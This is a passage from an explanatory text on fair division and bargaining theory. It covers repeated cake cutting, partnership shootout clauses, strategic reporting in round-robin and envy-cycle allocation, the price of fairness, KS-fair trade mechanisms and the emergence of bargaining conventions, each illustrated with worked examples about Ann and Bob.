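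Every Nash equilibrium gives Ann and Bob at least half each, because either could switch to the safe strategy. Empty threats can only change who gets the surplus. If Ann cuts and Bob threatens to take the piece she prefers unless she separates the flavours, she can do no better than separate them, and Bob gets all the chocolate.

A cutter who does not know the chooser's tastes can learn them by dividing the same kind of cake repeatedly. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) models the cake as a line that Ann cuts at one point before Bob chooses a piece. Bob's midpoint is the point that divides the cake into two pieces he values equally. If he always takes his favourite piece, she learns from his choice which side of the cut his midpoint is on. By cutting in the middle of the remaining range each time, she can locate it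 to within a thousandth of the cake in ten rounds. From then on she cuts just beside it, so that Bob leaves her the piece she prefers.

Brânzei and colleagues also prove that Bob can hold Ann's average to about half, whatever she does, while getting at least about half himself. But a self-interested Bob has little reason to use this strategy for its own sake, because he also gets about half when Ann exploits him. If each gets half of the chocolate-and-vanilla cake's value, both do worse than they could have, since a better division would have given each two thirds. The strategy is more useful as a threat, like Bob's refusals in the repeated ultimatum game.

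Limiting the number of cuts does not necessarily help the chooser either. If the chocolate lies in the middle of the cake with vanilla at both ends, a single cut gives Ann no more than half. With two cuts, she can offer Bob a strip of chocolate and keep three quarters. Bob gets half either way. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) makes the general point that a cutter can gain at least as much with several cuts as with one.

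### Naming a price for a firm

Partnership contracts often include a similar procedure, known as a Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's stake or sell their own at that price. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) analyses who gains from it.

Suppose Ann and Bob own equal halves of a firm that is worth x while they run it together and x + 20 to either alone. If both know x and Ann has to name a price at which Bob can either buy her half or sell her his, she sets a price that values the whole firm at x + 20. At a lower price Bob would buy her out cheaply, and at a higher one he would sell to her at a profit. Each ends up with half of x + 20. Partners with unequal stakes would share the gain of 20 in proportion to their stakes. The result can be the same if only Ann knows x, because there is an equilibrium in which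 Bob can infer x from her price.

Now suppose only Bob knows x, and Ann considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Her best price is 70, the middle value plus 20. If x is 90, Bob pays 35 for her half and owns a firm worth 110. If x is 10, he sells her his half for 35, and she owns a firm worth 30. On average, Bob gets 47.5 and Ann gets 22.5, less than the 25 she could expect if they stayed together.

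Morgan (2004), in *Dissolving a partnership (un)fairly*, likewise found that divide-and-choose systematically favours the chooser when the assets have the same uncertain value to everyone. Li, Xue and Wu (2013), in *Partnership dissolution and proprietary information*, show that a contract can make the allocation fair by requiring the better-informed partner to name the price, whereas choosing who names the price by lottery favours the informed partner.

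This remedy assumes that the partners are equally able and can both afford to buy. If only the informed partner can increase the firm's value, that partner can name a price that gives the other none of the gain. A rich partner can also name a price below the firm's value if the other lacks the cash to buy.

Most contracts make the shootout optional, which weakens it further. If both partners know x, Ann can offer to buy Bob's half for x/2 plus a penny. Bob accepts because refusing would leave him in the old partnership with x/2, and Ann keeps almost the whole gain, as in the ultimatum game. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had shootout clauses, but 82 per cent rarely or never used them.

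Their own experiment, with 116 students, supports the same conclusion. The firm was worth 150 or 400 to the partners together and 100 more to a sole owner, and the shootout was optional. When both partners knew the value, over 90 per cent of proposers made ordinary offers to buy or sell instead of using the shootout. With the less valuable firm, proposers earned 132 on average and responders 104. When an uninformed partner proposed for the more valuable firm, 51 per cent of pairs failed to separate. In that condition, informed partners earned 258 on average and uninformed partners 191.

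### Taking turns

Ann and Bob cannot cut a piano in half. Under round-robin, agents take turns picking whole goods. *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which each agent reports its values once. On each agent's turn, the procedure then picks the best remaining good for it according to that report.

Honest reports lead to an EF1 allocation. If Ann goes first, she likes each of her picks at least as much as the one Bob makes next, so she does not envy him. Bob can say the same about her once we set aside the first good she took. But honesty is not always the best strategy:

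| | Piano | Desk | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to Bob | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If both are honest, Ann gets the piano, Bob the desk and Ann the clock, which gives her a value of 5. If she claims to like the desk best, she gets it first, Bob takes the clock, and she then gets the piano, which gives her 7. Bob's value falls from 4 to 3, less than half of his total of 8, and he has no better reply. The outcome is still EF1, because without the desk Ann's bundle would be worth only 1 to him.

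*Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) notes that a rule that rewards honest reporting can guarantee EF1 only if it uses randomness. Designers can instead accept that agents will misreport and check whether the resulting equilibria are fair according to the agents' true values.

With two agents, every round-robin equilibrium without randomised reports is EF1. Ann, who picks first, can secure half of the total value by reporting honestly, whatever Bob does. After her first pick, Bob effectively goes first, so he can secure half of what remains. In equilibrium, each agent gets at least the amount they can secure.

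The 2021 paper claimed the same for any number of agents, but the claim is false. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, give a counterexample with three agents and eight goods. Ann picks first, then Bob, then Carol. Ann and Carol care only about how many goods they get, which their reports cannot change. Bob values a, b and c at 8 each, x, y and z at 5 each, and p and q at 2 each. The agents report these rankings:

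| Agent | Reported ranking | Goods received |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q | a, b, c |
| Bob | x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q | x, y, z |
| Carol | p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c | p, q |

Bob values his own bundle at 15 but any two of Ann's goods at 16, so the allocation is not EF1. He still cannot gain by changing his report. If he takes b first, Ann takes c. If he then takes x, Carol takes y, Ann takes z, and he is left with q, which again gives him a bundle worth 15 to him.

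Honest reporting would have led to this second outcome, which is EF1. Bob has no selfish reason to prefer it, because his payoff is the same in both and does not include envy. His 15 is also more than a third of his total of 43, so he gets a proportional share even in the equilibrium that violates EF1.

A weaker guarantee holds for any number of agents. In every equilibrium without randomised reports, each agent values its own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's bundle with the best good removed. Each agent also either has a proportional share or would reach one by adding a single good. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that the guaranteed fraction cannot exceed two thirds, but its exact value is still unknown. At least one equilibrium is always EF1, but the rules don't ensure that agents choose it.

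### When strategy improves on honesty

With two agents, a version of divide-and-choose can be fairer under strategic play than under honest play. The procedure takes the goods from most to least valuable, using the cutter's reported values, and adds each to whichever of two piles is worth less so far. The chooser then takes the pile they prefer.

Suppose five goods are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to both agents. If the cutter is honest, the piles are worth 7 and 5, and she gets 5. By misreporting, she can create any two piles, including 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2, which guarantee her 6. This is her maximin share, the most she could secure if she divided the goods and got the worse pile. The 2021 paper proves that both agents get at least their maximin shares in every equilibrium of this procedure where neither randomises their reports. The correction does not affect that result.

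### Swapping bundles to remove envy

Envy-cycle elimination hands out goods one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies. If Ann envies Bob and Bob envies Ann, they swap bundles, and longer cycles of envy work the same way. With honest reports, the final allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1). But agents can claim or hide envy to influence who gets the next good. *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026) shows that this can prevent any stable outcome.

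In the simplest example, Ann and Bob divide three goods, all worth the same to both. On each turn, the agent receiving a good gets the one it claims to like best. Ann receives the first good. Suppose Bob ends up with only one good if he reports his values truthfully. He can instead claim that Ann's first good is worth 1 and the others half as much each. He then appears to envy her until he has received both remaining goods.

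Ann can respond by claiming to want only the good that Bob ranks second. She gets it first, Bob gets his reported favourite, and his apparent envy disappears. The third good goes to Ann because the procedure breaks ties in her favour. Whatever they report, one of them gets at most one good and could get two by reporting differently, so no pair of definite reports is an equilibrium.

Amanatidis and colleagues therefore also ask how fair an allocation is to an agent who gives the best reply to the others' reports, whether or not the others do the same. A fraction in the table means that the agent values its own bundle at no less than that fraction of any other agent's bundle with one good removed.

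| Number of agents | Goods come in a fixed order | Agent gets the good it claims to value most | Agent gets goods from a separate wish list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | EF1 | one half | EF1 |
| 3 | no guarantee | one third | one third |
| 4 or more | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The first column describes the standard version of the procedure. With two agents, Bob can stop Ann's bundle from growing once he values it more than his own final bundle, by claiming that its newest good is immensely valuable. By that report, he envies her for as long as she holds the good, so he either swaps bundles with her or receives all the remaining goods. With more agents, the others may receive those goods instead.

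The example with four agents has only three goods. Ann gets the piano, Bob gets the desk, and Dan, who is last in line, gets nothing whatever he reports. If Dan claims to envy Bob, the clock goes to Carol. If he doesn't, it goes to Bob, who then has two goods while Dan has none. Both reports are therefore best replies for Dan, and the agents' reports form an equilibrium in either case, but only the claim of envy leads to an EF1 allocation.

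The example depends on Carol's claim that the desk is worthless to her. In the versions where agents choose their goods, an agent who plays a best reply regains some protection if all the other agents report a positive value for every good. With four agents and additive values, the guaranteed fraction is one sixth.

### Shares an agent can secure alone

In the versions of envy-cycle elimination where agents choose their goods, an agent can secure at least n/(2n − 1) of its maximin share by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, even if they report zeros. With four agents, that is four sevenths. This guarantee does not help Dan, whose maximin share is 0 because dividing three goods into four piles leaves at least one pile empty.

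If an agent can guarantee herself a share whatever the others do, she gets at least that share in every equilibrium. She can also secure it when the others make mistakes or never reach an equilibrium. Ann can guarantee herself half of the cake in this way, but not three quarters. If she tries for three quarters and Bob actually prefers vanilla, he takes the large piece and leaves her with a quarter.

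EF1 is different because it also depends on what the others receive. In round-robin, an agent can guarantee EF1 from its own point of view by reporting honestly, even if everyone else misreports. By misreporting, it may give up that guarantee for a more valuable bundle or, like Bob with his 15, for one that is worth no more. Finding the most profitable report can be computationally hard when there are many agents, but an agent that cannot find it can still report honestly and keep the guarantee.

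## How much total gain does fairness cost?

Ann and Bob can divide the chocolate-and-vanilla cake so that each gets two thirds of its value. If Bob took all the chocolate and Ann all the vanilla, he would get 1 and she would get 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The equal division gives them 1.33 in total, which is 11 per cent less. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, study losses of this kind:

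price of fairness = 1 − (total utility under the fair division) / (largest possible total)

### How large the loss can get

Suppose four people share one hour on a machine. Two of them can finish their work in half an hour each, and the other two need the whole hour. Each person values finished work at 1 and partly finished work in proportion to how much is done. The total value is largest, at 2, if the two quick people split the hour.

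With many agents, the Nash solution still maximises the product of the gains. Here it gives everyone 15 minutes. The quick people get a utility of 0.5 each and the slow ones 0.25, for a total of 1.5, so the price of fairness is 25 per cent. The max-min standard, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, gives everyone a utility of one third, so the price of fairness is 33 per cent.

Now suppose there are n people. Of these, k are quick and need 1/k of an hour each, while the others need the whole hour. The largest possible total is k. Under the Nash solution, everyone gets 1/n of the hour, which is worth k/n to a quick person and 1/n to a slow one. The fraction of the largest total that remains is

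(k × k/n + (n − k) × 1/n) / k = k/n + 1/k − 1/n.

It is smallest when k is the square root of n. Under max-min, everyone gets a utility of 1/(n − k + 1), so the remaining fraction is n/(k(n − k + 1)), which is smallest when k is (n + 1)/2. Putting these values of k into the two formulas gives

- Nash: price ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
- max-min: price ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

Bertsimas and colleagues proved that no problem exceeds these bounds if the set of feasible utilities is convex and everyone has the same maximum possible utility.

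| Number of agents | Highest price, Nash | Highest price, max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The cake example reaches the max-min bound for two agents. The Nash bound is slightly too high for two agents because it assumes 1.41 quick people, and the number must be whole. Direct calculation gives a true maximum loss of 6.7 per cent. As groups grow, the maximum loss approaches 100 per cent under both rules. It rises faster under max-min, which gives the most time to the people who achieve least with it.

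### What Ann and Bob lose

When Ann and Bob divide one unit of the good, their largest possible total gain is 2, which they reach by giving Bob everything. If we halve Bob's utility function, the largest total is 1.25, which they reach by giving Ann three quarters of the good and Bob the rest.

| Division | Price of fairness, original scale | Price of fairness, Bob's scale halved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the good | 4.3% | 3.4% |
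| KS | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Nash | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| Egalitarian | 17.2% | 1.1% |

The Nash and egalitarian prices on the original scale are above the bounds for two agents. This is possible because the bounds assume that both agents have the same largest utility, while Bob's is twice Ann's on that scale.

Under the Nash solution, Ann gets two thirds of the good on both scales, but the price falls from about 9 per cent to half a per cent. If we wrote Bob's utility as 1.15√(1 − x), the price would be zero, because the Nash division would also maximise the sum of utilities. If we multiplied his utility by larger and larger numbers, the price would approach 42 per cent. The goods and the agents' preferences are the same in all these cases, so the price of fairness is meaningful only if the agents' utilities have a common unit, such as money.

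Even with a common unit, the price does not measure waste, because every division in the table is Pareto-efficient. Compared with giving Bob everything, the Nash division gives him 0.85 less and Ann 0.67 more, and the price is the difference, 0.18, divided by 2. Anyone who thinks Bob had no claim to the whole unit can reasonably deny that this is a cost.

### Fair pay when agents choose what to do

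Fairness can also affect how much there is to divide. Demeze-Jouatsa, Pongou and Tondji (2021), in *A Free and Fair Economy*, study agents who each choose an action, such as how much to work, and then share the output. They impose four principles on pay:

- Anonymity: pay does not depend on an agent's identity.
- Local efficiency: the agents share the entire output.
- Unproductivity: an agent who never adds anything to output gets nothing.
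- Marginality: if a new technology makes an agent's contributions larger, that agent's pay must not fall.

Only one pay rule satisfies all four. It is a version of the Shapley value in which agents switch one at a time from doing nothing to their chosen actions, and each earns the average change in output that their switch causes.

Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues prove that this rule always produces an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, while other pay rules may not. Suppose Ann and Bob can each work the early shift, work the late shift or stay at home. If both work, they produce 1 in total, whichever shifts they choose. If only one works, that person produces 0.2 and keeps it. If their employer pays everything to Ann when the shifts match and everything to Bob when they differ, one of them always wants to change shifts. Under the fair rule, each gets 0.5 when both work, and neither can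 gain by changing shifts or staying at home.

With two agents, an equilibrium always exists. One is the pair of actions that maximizes half the sum of their joint output and the two amounts they would produce alone with the same actions. If either agent changes action, this half-sum changes by exactly as much as that agent's pay, so neither can gain by changing when it is at its largest.

The equilibrium may still be inefficient. Suppose Ann and Bob produce 4 if both use a new tool, 2 if both use an old one, and nothing otherwise. The fair rule splits the output equally, but if both use the old tool, neither can gain by switching alone. Each then gets 1 instead of 2.

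This cannot happen if the technology is strictly monotonic, which roughly means that more input from any agent always raises output. Each agent's pay then rises with its own input whatever the others do, so all agents contribute as much as they can. Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and Pareto-efficient in this case.

Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues leave the cost of effort out of their basic model. Suppose a project yields 1 only if both Ann and Bob work on it, and the work costs her 0.6 and him 0.3. The project is worth doing because it yields 0.1 more than it costs. But Ann and Bob are equally productive, so the fair rule pays them 0.5 each, and Ann won't work for less than her cost. Paying her 0.65 and Bob 0.35 would make the project worthwhile for both. When Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues apply their model to a firm with costly labour, they likewise find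 that fair bonuses lead to efficient production only if the costs are not too high.

The four principles also give no income to people who cannot produce anything. Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues therefore add a tax on output and divide the revenue equally among all agents. An equilibrium in which no agent randomises exists at every tax rate, and it is still unique and efficient if the technology is strictly monotonic.

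With other technologies, at least one equilibrium is efficient if the tax rate is above some threshold. At a rate of 100 per cent, for example, everyone gets an equal share of the output and so wants it to be as large as possible. But there may also be inefficient equilibria. Ann and Bob can get stuck with the old tool at any tax rate, because if either of them switched alone, the output would fall to zero.

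### Equal prices for a shared resource

Some games have many equilibria because the agents share a limited resource. Suppose two drivers each want one unit of charge for their cars, but only one is available. Once they have used the whole unit, neither can take more and neither wants less, so every division of it is an equilibrium, as in the demand game, and the equity guarantee is 0.

Engineers often select the equilibrium at which all agents have the same shadow price. An agent's shadow price is the rate at which its costs would fall if it had slightly more of the resource. Many engineers consider this equilibrium fair because it treats all agents as if they paid the same price for the resource.

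*The Limits of Fairness of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) shows that this argument requires the agents' costs to have a common unit. In a simplified version of the paper's charging example, a driver who gets u units has a cost of (1 − u)² and a shadow price of 2(1 − u). The shadow prices are equal when each driver gets half.

Multiplying the first driver's cost by 3 doesn't change her preferences, but equal shadow prices now require 3(1 − u) = u, so she gets three quarters of the charge. If drivers report their own costs, they therefore have a reason to exaggerate them.

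Hall and colleagues also prove that if no agent's costs depend on what the others do, the equilibrium with equal shadow prices minimises total cost. Selecting that equilibrium is then the same as applying the utilitarian solution, so its price of fairness is zero by definition, no matter how unequal the result is.

One proposal is to choose a standard of fairness first and then select the equilibrium that best satisfies it. If the disagreement point is that neither driver gets any charge, the Nash solution gives each driver half on both scales. Computing this selection is practical for small problems with a single shared limit, but is still an open problem for larger ones with several limits.

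*Nash Equilibrium Based Fairness* instead treats the result of competition without cartels as fair, even if it is inefficient. The aim is to find an efficient allocation that improves on this equilibrium, if possible by the same proportion for everyone. In the congestion game, two senders who both cheat get 1 each, so an improvement to 2 each would meet this standard. But the game also has an equilibrium in which one sender gets 3 and the other 1. That equilibrium is already efficient, so by the same reasoning it would count as fair too.

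### Trade when values are private

A buyer and a seller can both measure their gains in a common unit, money, but neither knows what the good is worth to the other.

Suppose Ann owns a painting that is worth s to her and b to Bob. Each value is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trade creates a gain of b − s whenever b is larger than s. A designer can have Bob pay s and Ann receive b whenever they trade. As in Vickrey's auction, neither trader's report affects their own price, so neither can gain by lying. But each of them gains b − s, so together they gain twice what the trade creates, and somebody else must pay the difference. This subsidy averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade.

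Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that other payment rules cannot solve this problem either. In the version that Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, use, no mechanism can in general meet all four of these conditions:

1. The traders exchange the good whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
2. Each trader does best on average by reporting honestly if the other does.
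3. Each trader, knowing their own value, expects to gain at least nothing by taking part.
4. The mechanism needs no subsidy on average.

The theorem applies when the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap. If Bob's value were always above 0.5 and Ann's always below it, a fixed price of 0.5 would meet all four conditions.

Here, a truthful mechanism is one that meets the last three conditions. The best truthful mechanism for Ann and Bob has them trade only when b exceeds s by at least a quarter, which keeps 84 per cent of the possible gain. Liu and colleagues prove that the best truthful mechanism keeps at least half of the possible gain for any independent distributions of values, as long as the average gain is finite, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed in general. Earlier results had placed the worst case between 32 and 74 per cent.

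### Why equal expected gains can destroy most of the trade

Private information thus reduces the total gain even without a fairness requirement. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag, 2025) measures the further loss from requiring fairness by comparing fair truthful mechanisms with the best truthful mechanism.

They focus especially on the case where everybody knows that the good is worth nothing to the seller, as with copies of a digital product. If everybody also knew what it was worth to Bob, Ann could charge half that amount, and she and Bob would split the whole gain equally. When only Bob knows his value, a price of 0 still achieves the whole gain because he always buys, but Ann gets none of it.

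One natural requirement is that Ann and Bob expect equal gains before Bob learns his value. If his value is uniform between 0 and 1, he buys at a price of p with probability 1 − p. Ann expects to gain p(1 − p) and Bob expects to gain (1 − p)²/2. At a price of 1/3, each expects to gain 0.22. Together they keep 89 per cent of the possible expected gain of 0.5.

Equality can eliminate a much larger share of the gain with other distributions. Suppose Bob's value is between 1 and some large number K, and is at least p with probability 1/p for every p in that range. This is an equal-revenue distribution, since Ann expects p × 1/p = 1 at any price p in the range. No truthful mechanism can give her more than 1, so if Bob must expect the same as Ann, the traders expect at most 2 together. But the good is worth 1 + ln K to Bob on average. For K = 1,000 that is 7.9, so equality eliminates about three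 quarters of the gain. The fraction that remains approaches zero as K grows.

When K = 1,000 and the price is 1, Bob always buys, and his expected gain is 6.9. His expected gain falls to 1 only if the price rises to 368, at which he buys about once in 368 times. Ann's expected gain is 1 at either price, so the increase lowers Bob's expected gain by 5.9 without raising hers. Babaioff and colleagues also construct a distribution for which equalizing the traders' expected gains leaves both with only a tiny fraction of what each could otherwise get.

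The loss comes from requiring the expected gains to be exactly equal. A rule that first maximized the smaller expected gain, and then the larger one, would choose a price of 1 in the equal-revenue example and lose none of the total gain.

### Equal fractions of each trader's ideal

Babaioff and colleagues propose a standard based on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A trader's ideal is the most they could expect to gain from any truthful mechanism. A mechanism is KS-fair if both traders expect to gain the same fraction of their ideals.

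With a uniform buyer, Ann's ideal is an expected gain of 0.25, at a price of 0.5, and Bob's is 0.5, at a price of 0. At a price of p, Ann gets a fraction 4p(1 − p) of her ideal and Bob gets a fraction (1 − p)² of his. The two fractions are equal when 4p = 1 − p, which gives a price of 0.2.

| Price | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Ann's fraction of her ideal | Bob's fraction of his ideal | Total gain kept |
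|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 (KS-fair) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 64% | 64% | 96% |
| 0.25 (Nash) | 0.19 | 0.28 | 75% | 56% | 94% |
| 0.33 (equal gains) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 89% | 44% | 89% |
| 0.50 (best for Ann) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 100% | 25% | 75% |

KS-fairness reduces total gain less than requiring equal gains does, because Ann's ideal already reflects how little a truthful mechanism can earn for her. In the equal-revenue example with K = 1,000, a price of 0.89 gives each trader 89 per cent of their ideal. Bob always buys at that price, so no total gain is lost.

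If Ann could set the price herself, she would charge the uniform buyer 0.5, and the two would achieve only 75 per cent of the possible total gain. Requiring KS-fairness would raise that total. Babaioff and colleagues point out that a regulator could let a monopolist choose any KS-fair truthful mechanism. The monopolist could then increase their own expected gain only by increasing the other trader's in proportion, so the best mechanism for one would also be best for the other.

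However, KS-fairness applies only to average gains. At a price of 0.2, Ann gains 0.2 from every sale, while Bob gains 0.7 if the good is worth 0.9 to him, 0.05 if it is worth 0.25, and nothing if it is worth less than the price. Babaioff and colleagues find that versions of the standard that apply after the traders learn their values rule out all trade.

### What KS-fairness can guarantee

When both values are private, a designer can make a mechanism KS-fair by using a weighted coin to decide which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With a fair coin, each trader makes the offer half the time and so expects at least half of their ideal. If one trader expects a smaller fraction of their ideal than the other, the designer can weight the coin towards that trader until the fractions are equal. This raises the smaller fraction, so both traders still expect at least half.

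No truthful mechanism can create more gain than the sum of the two ideals. The weighted coin therefore achieves at least 50 per cent of the gain of the best truthful mechanism, whatever the distributions. Combined with Liu and colleagues' result, this means a KS-fair truthful mechanism can always achieve at least a quarter of the gain possible with full information, though the true worst case may be better.

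The 50 per cent guarantee cannot be improved in general, even if everybody knows that the good is worth nothing to Ann. Babaioff and colleagues construct an example in which there is a tiny chance that the good is worth an enormous amount to Bob. Ann can earn her ideal only by charging a price that he would pay in that case, but most of the total gain comes from cases where he values the good less. A high price therefore loses most of the total gain, while a low price gives Ann almost none of her ideal. The designer has to mix the two prices about equally, which keeps about half of the gain. Any KS-fair fixed price would keep almost none of it.

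Much better guarantees are possible if the distribution satisfies one of two common conditions:

- It is regular if Ann's expected revenue, plotted against the probability of a sale, never curves upwards. Each increase in that probability then adds no more revenue than the one before.
- It has a monotone hazard rate if, as the price rises, each further step loses at least as large a fraction of the remaining buyers. This condition is stricter than regularity, but the uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it.

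| What the traders and the designer know | Fair mechanism | Gain it is sure to keep | Upper limit for any KS-fair truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two distributions | Weighted coin | 50% | 50% |
| Both distributions have monotone hazard rates | Weighted coin | 58% | not settled |
| Good worth nothing to seller, regular buyer | Fixed price | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Good worth nothing to seller, buyer with monotone hazard rate | Fixed price | 91.3% | 94.4% |

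The percentages compare each mechanism with the best truthful one. Babaioff and colleagues calculated the guarantees of 85.1 and 91.3 per cent numerically. The upper limits of 87.7 and 94.4 per cent come from particular distributions for which no KS-fair truthful mechanism does better.

A fixed price is simple, and neither trader can gain by lying about whether to accept it. It can also keep more of the total gain than the coin does. With the uniform buyer, the KS-fair coin lets Ann make the offer 57 per cent of the time and keeps 86 per cent of the gain, while the price of 0.2 keeps 96 per cent. But when Ann's value is also private, fixed prices can lose almost all of the gain, even if both distributions have monotone hazard rates.

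Maximising the product of the expected gains, as the Nash solution requires, also guarantees 50 per cent in general, but no more. Babaioff and colleagues prefer KS-fairness because what it equalises is explicit, and because a mechanism that maximises the product may be complicated.

### Learning a fair price

To choose a KS-fair price, the designer must know how the traders' values are distributed. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann, 2026) studies a platform that does not know the distribution. In each round, a new seller and buyer arrive, the platform posts a price, and it learns only whether each accepts.

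The platform combines the seller's and buyer's gains from each trade into one score. Bachoc and colleagues require the score to equal the common gain when both traders gain the same amount, to scale with the gains, and to be zero when one trader gets everything. These requirements, together with a condition on how the score aggregates the two gains, leave a family of averages. The geometric mean, which corresponds to the Nash solution, is at one end. At the other end, the family approaches the smaller of the two gains, reflecting John Rawls's concern for the worst off. For gains of 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.2 at the Nash end and 0.1 at the Rawls end.

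With the uniform buyer and a good worth nothing to Ann, the best price is 1/4 at the Nash end, the same as under the Nash solution, and 1/3 at the Rawls end, the same as under equal expected gains. These prices reduce the total gain by 6 and 11 per cent, respectively.

Even when both traders accept a price, the platform does not observe how much either gains. If sellers' and buyers' values are independent, it can estimate the average score by combining answers to many different prices. Halving the error in the score of the recommended price takes roughly four times as many rounds. The platform can use the same data for every score in the family, so it can collect the data before deciding how much weight to give the worse-off trader.

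The platform also falls short while it learns, because it has to try some unfair or unsuccessful prices. If it plans for a thousand times as many rounds, its average shortfall per round falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. But if there is no limit on how the seller's and buyer's values in a round can be related, the average shortfall may never shrink, whatever pricing strategy the platform uses.

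## What happens when agents hold different standards of fairness?

So far a designer has chosen the standard of fairness and written it into the rules. Agents who bargain without a designer bring their own standards. In the demand game, every efficient split is an equilibrium, so Ann's best demand depends on what she thinks Bob considers normal.

### Standards as meeting points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but people expected others to think of Grand Central. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. An equal split can be a focal point in the demand game. Ann then asks for half because she expects Bob to do the same, even if she doesn't care how much he gets.

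Ken Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved because they let a group settle on an efficient equilibrium without fighting over which one. On his account, people apply the norm by imagining the bargain they would strike if they didn't know which role they would have. Nobody enforces that bargain, so anyone who would rather have had the other role will ask to renegotiate it. This favours the egalitarian solution, with gains measured on a scale set by the group's shared habits of comparing one person's gains with another's.

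A focal point works only if both agents have the same one in mind. For Ann and Bob, an equal split, the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution, the Nash solution and the egalitarian solution are all candidates, and they give Ann between 50 and 83 per cent of the good.

### Which conventions survive mistakes?

In 1993 Peyton Young modelled how a convention might develop without any prior standard. Bargainers from a population of Anns and a population of Bobs meet at random and play the demand game. They usually choose the best reply to the demands they remember from the other population, but occasionally somebody makes a random demand. If random demands are rare, the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that takes the most random demands to overturn.

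Suppose the convention is an equal split, and a few Bobs mistakenly ask for an extra hundredth of the good. An Ann can keep asking for 0.50 and sometimes get nothing, or ask for 0.49 and always get it. She gives in once 2 per cent of the Bobs she remembers have asked for more. If the Anns make the same mistake, a Bob gives in once only 1 per cent of the Anns he remembers have asked for more, because losing a hundredth of the good reduces his utility by a smaller proportion. The convention therefore shifts more easily in Ann's favour. At the Nash solution, where Ann gets two thirds, both thresholds are 1.5 per cent, and no other convention is as hard to overturn.

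Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, studied a different game, which is like the matching protocol but with a longer list of divisions. Both agents get nothing unless they name the same one. The long-run convention depends on how people deviate. Here is Ann's share in each case.

| | Deviators may name any division | Deviators only ask for more |
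|---|---|---|
| All deviations are equally likely | 0.62 (KS) | 0.67 (Nash) |
| Costly deviations are less likely | 0.75 (a new solution) | 0.83 (egalitarian) |

Deliberately asking for more therefore produces the egalitarian solution only if people also deviate less often when they have more to lose.

Suppose some Anns start asking for an extra hundredth. The Bobs will follow only when slightly more than half of the Anns have done so, and vice versa. If everyone is equally likely to deviate, the small differences between these thresholds decide the outcome, and they balance at the Nash solution. If agents deviate less often when they would lose more, that effect outweighs these differences. At the Nash division, an Ann who deviates alone loses 0.67 and a Bob loses 1.15, so the Anns experiment far more often. The convention moves in their favour until both would lose the same amount by deviating,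 which happens at the egalitarian solution.

This solution requires comparing the agents' utilities, and their behaviour provides the comparison, because Bob's unit of utility measures how strongly a possible loss deters him from experimenting. If losses deterred him half as much, Ann's share would settle at 0.62 instead of 0.83.

The type of game matters too. Serrano contrasts the egalitarian result with Young's model, in which deviations do not depend on payoffs. But according to Hwang and colleagues, the demand game still leads to the Nash solution if the only change is that people are less likely to make errors that would lose them more. If people also deviate only by asking for more, the resulting division is more equal than the Nash solution.

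Hwang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 students in Hong Kong, in five sessions of 200 rounds. The students could not see the other side's payoffs, so they could not apply a fairness norm from outside the laboratory. In 83 per cent of the 1,012 choices that were not best replies, students asked for more than they would have with the best reply, and students with less to lose deviated more often. Both findings fit the conditions for the egalitarian result. However, students settled on the Nash division in three sessions and on the egalitarian division in only one, and 200 rounds are too few to reveal a long-run norm. In three pilot sessions, the students could see both sides' payoffs, and they reached the egalitarian division within a few rounds every time. They may have used it as a focal point.

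### Unequal norms between groups

A convention can also depend on who is bargaining. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents who could demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. When all the agents looked alike, equal division was the only possible norm, because two identical agents had no way to decide which of them should demand 70.

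The researchers then labelled half of the agents "dark" and half "light". The labels meant nothing, but agents could remember how each group had behaved. In one run with 100 agents, the two groups settled within 225 rounds on a norm that gave dark agents 70 per cent and light agents 30 per cent when they bargained with each other. Within each group, agents still divided the pie equally.

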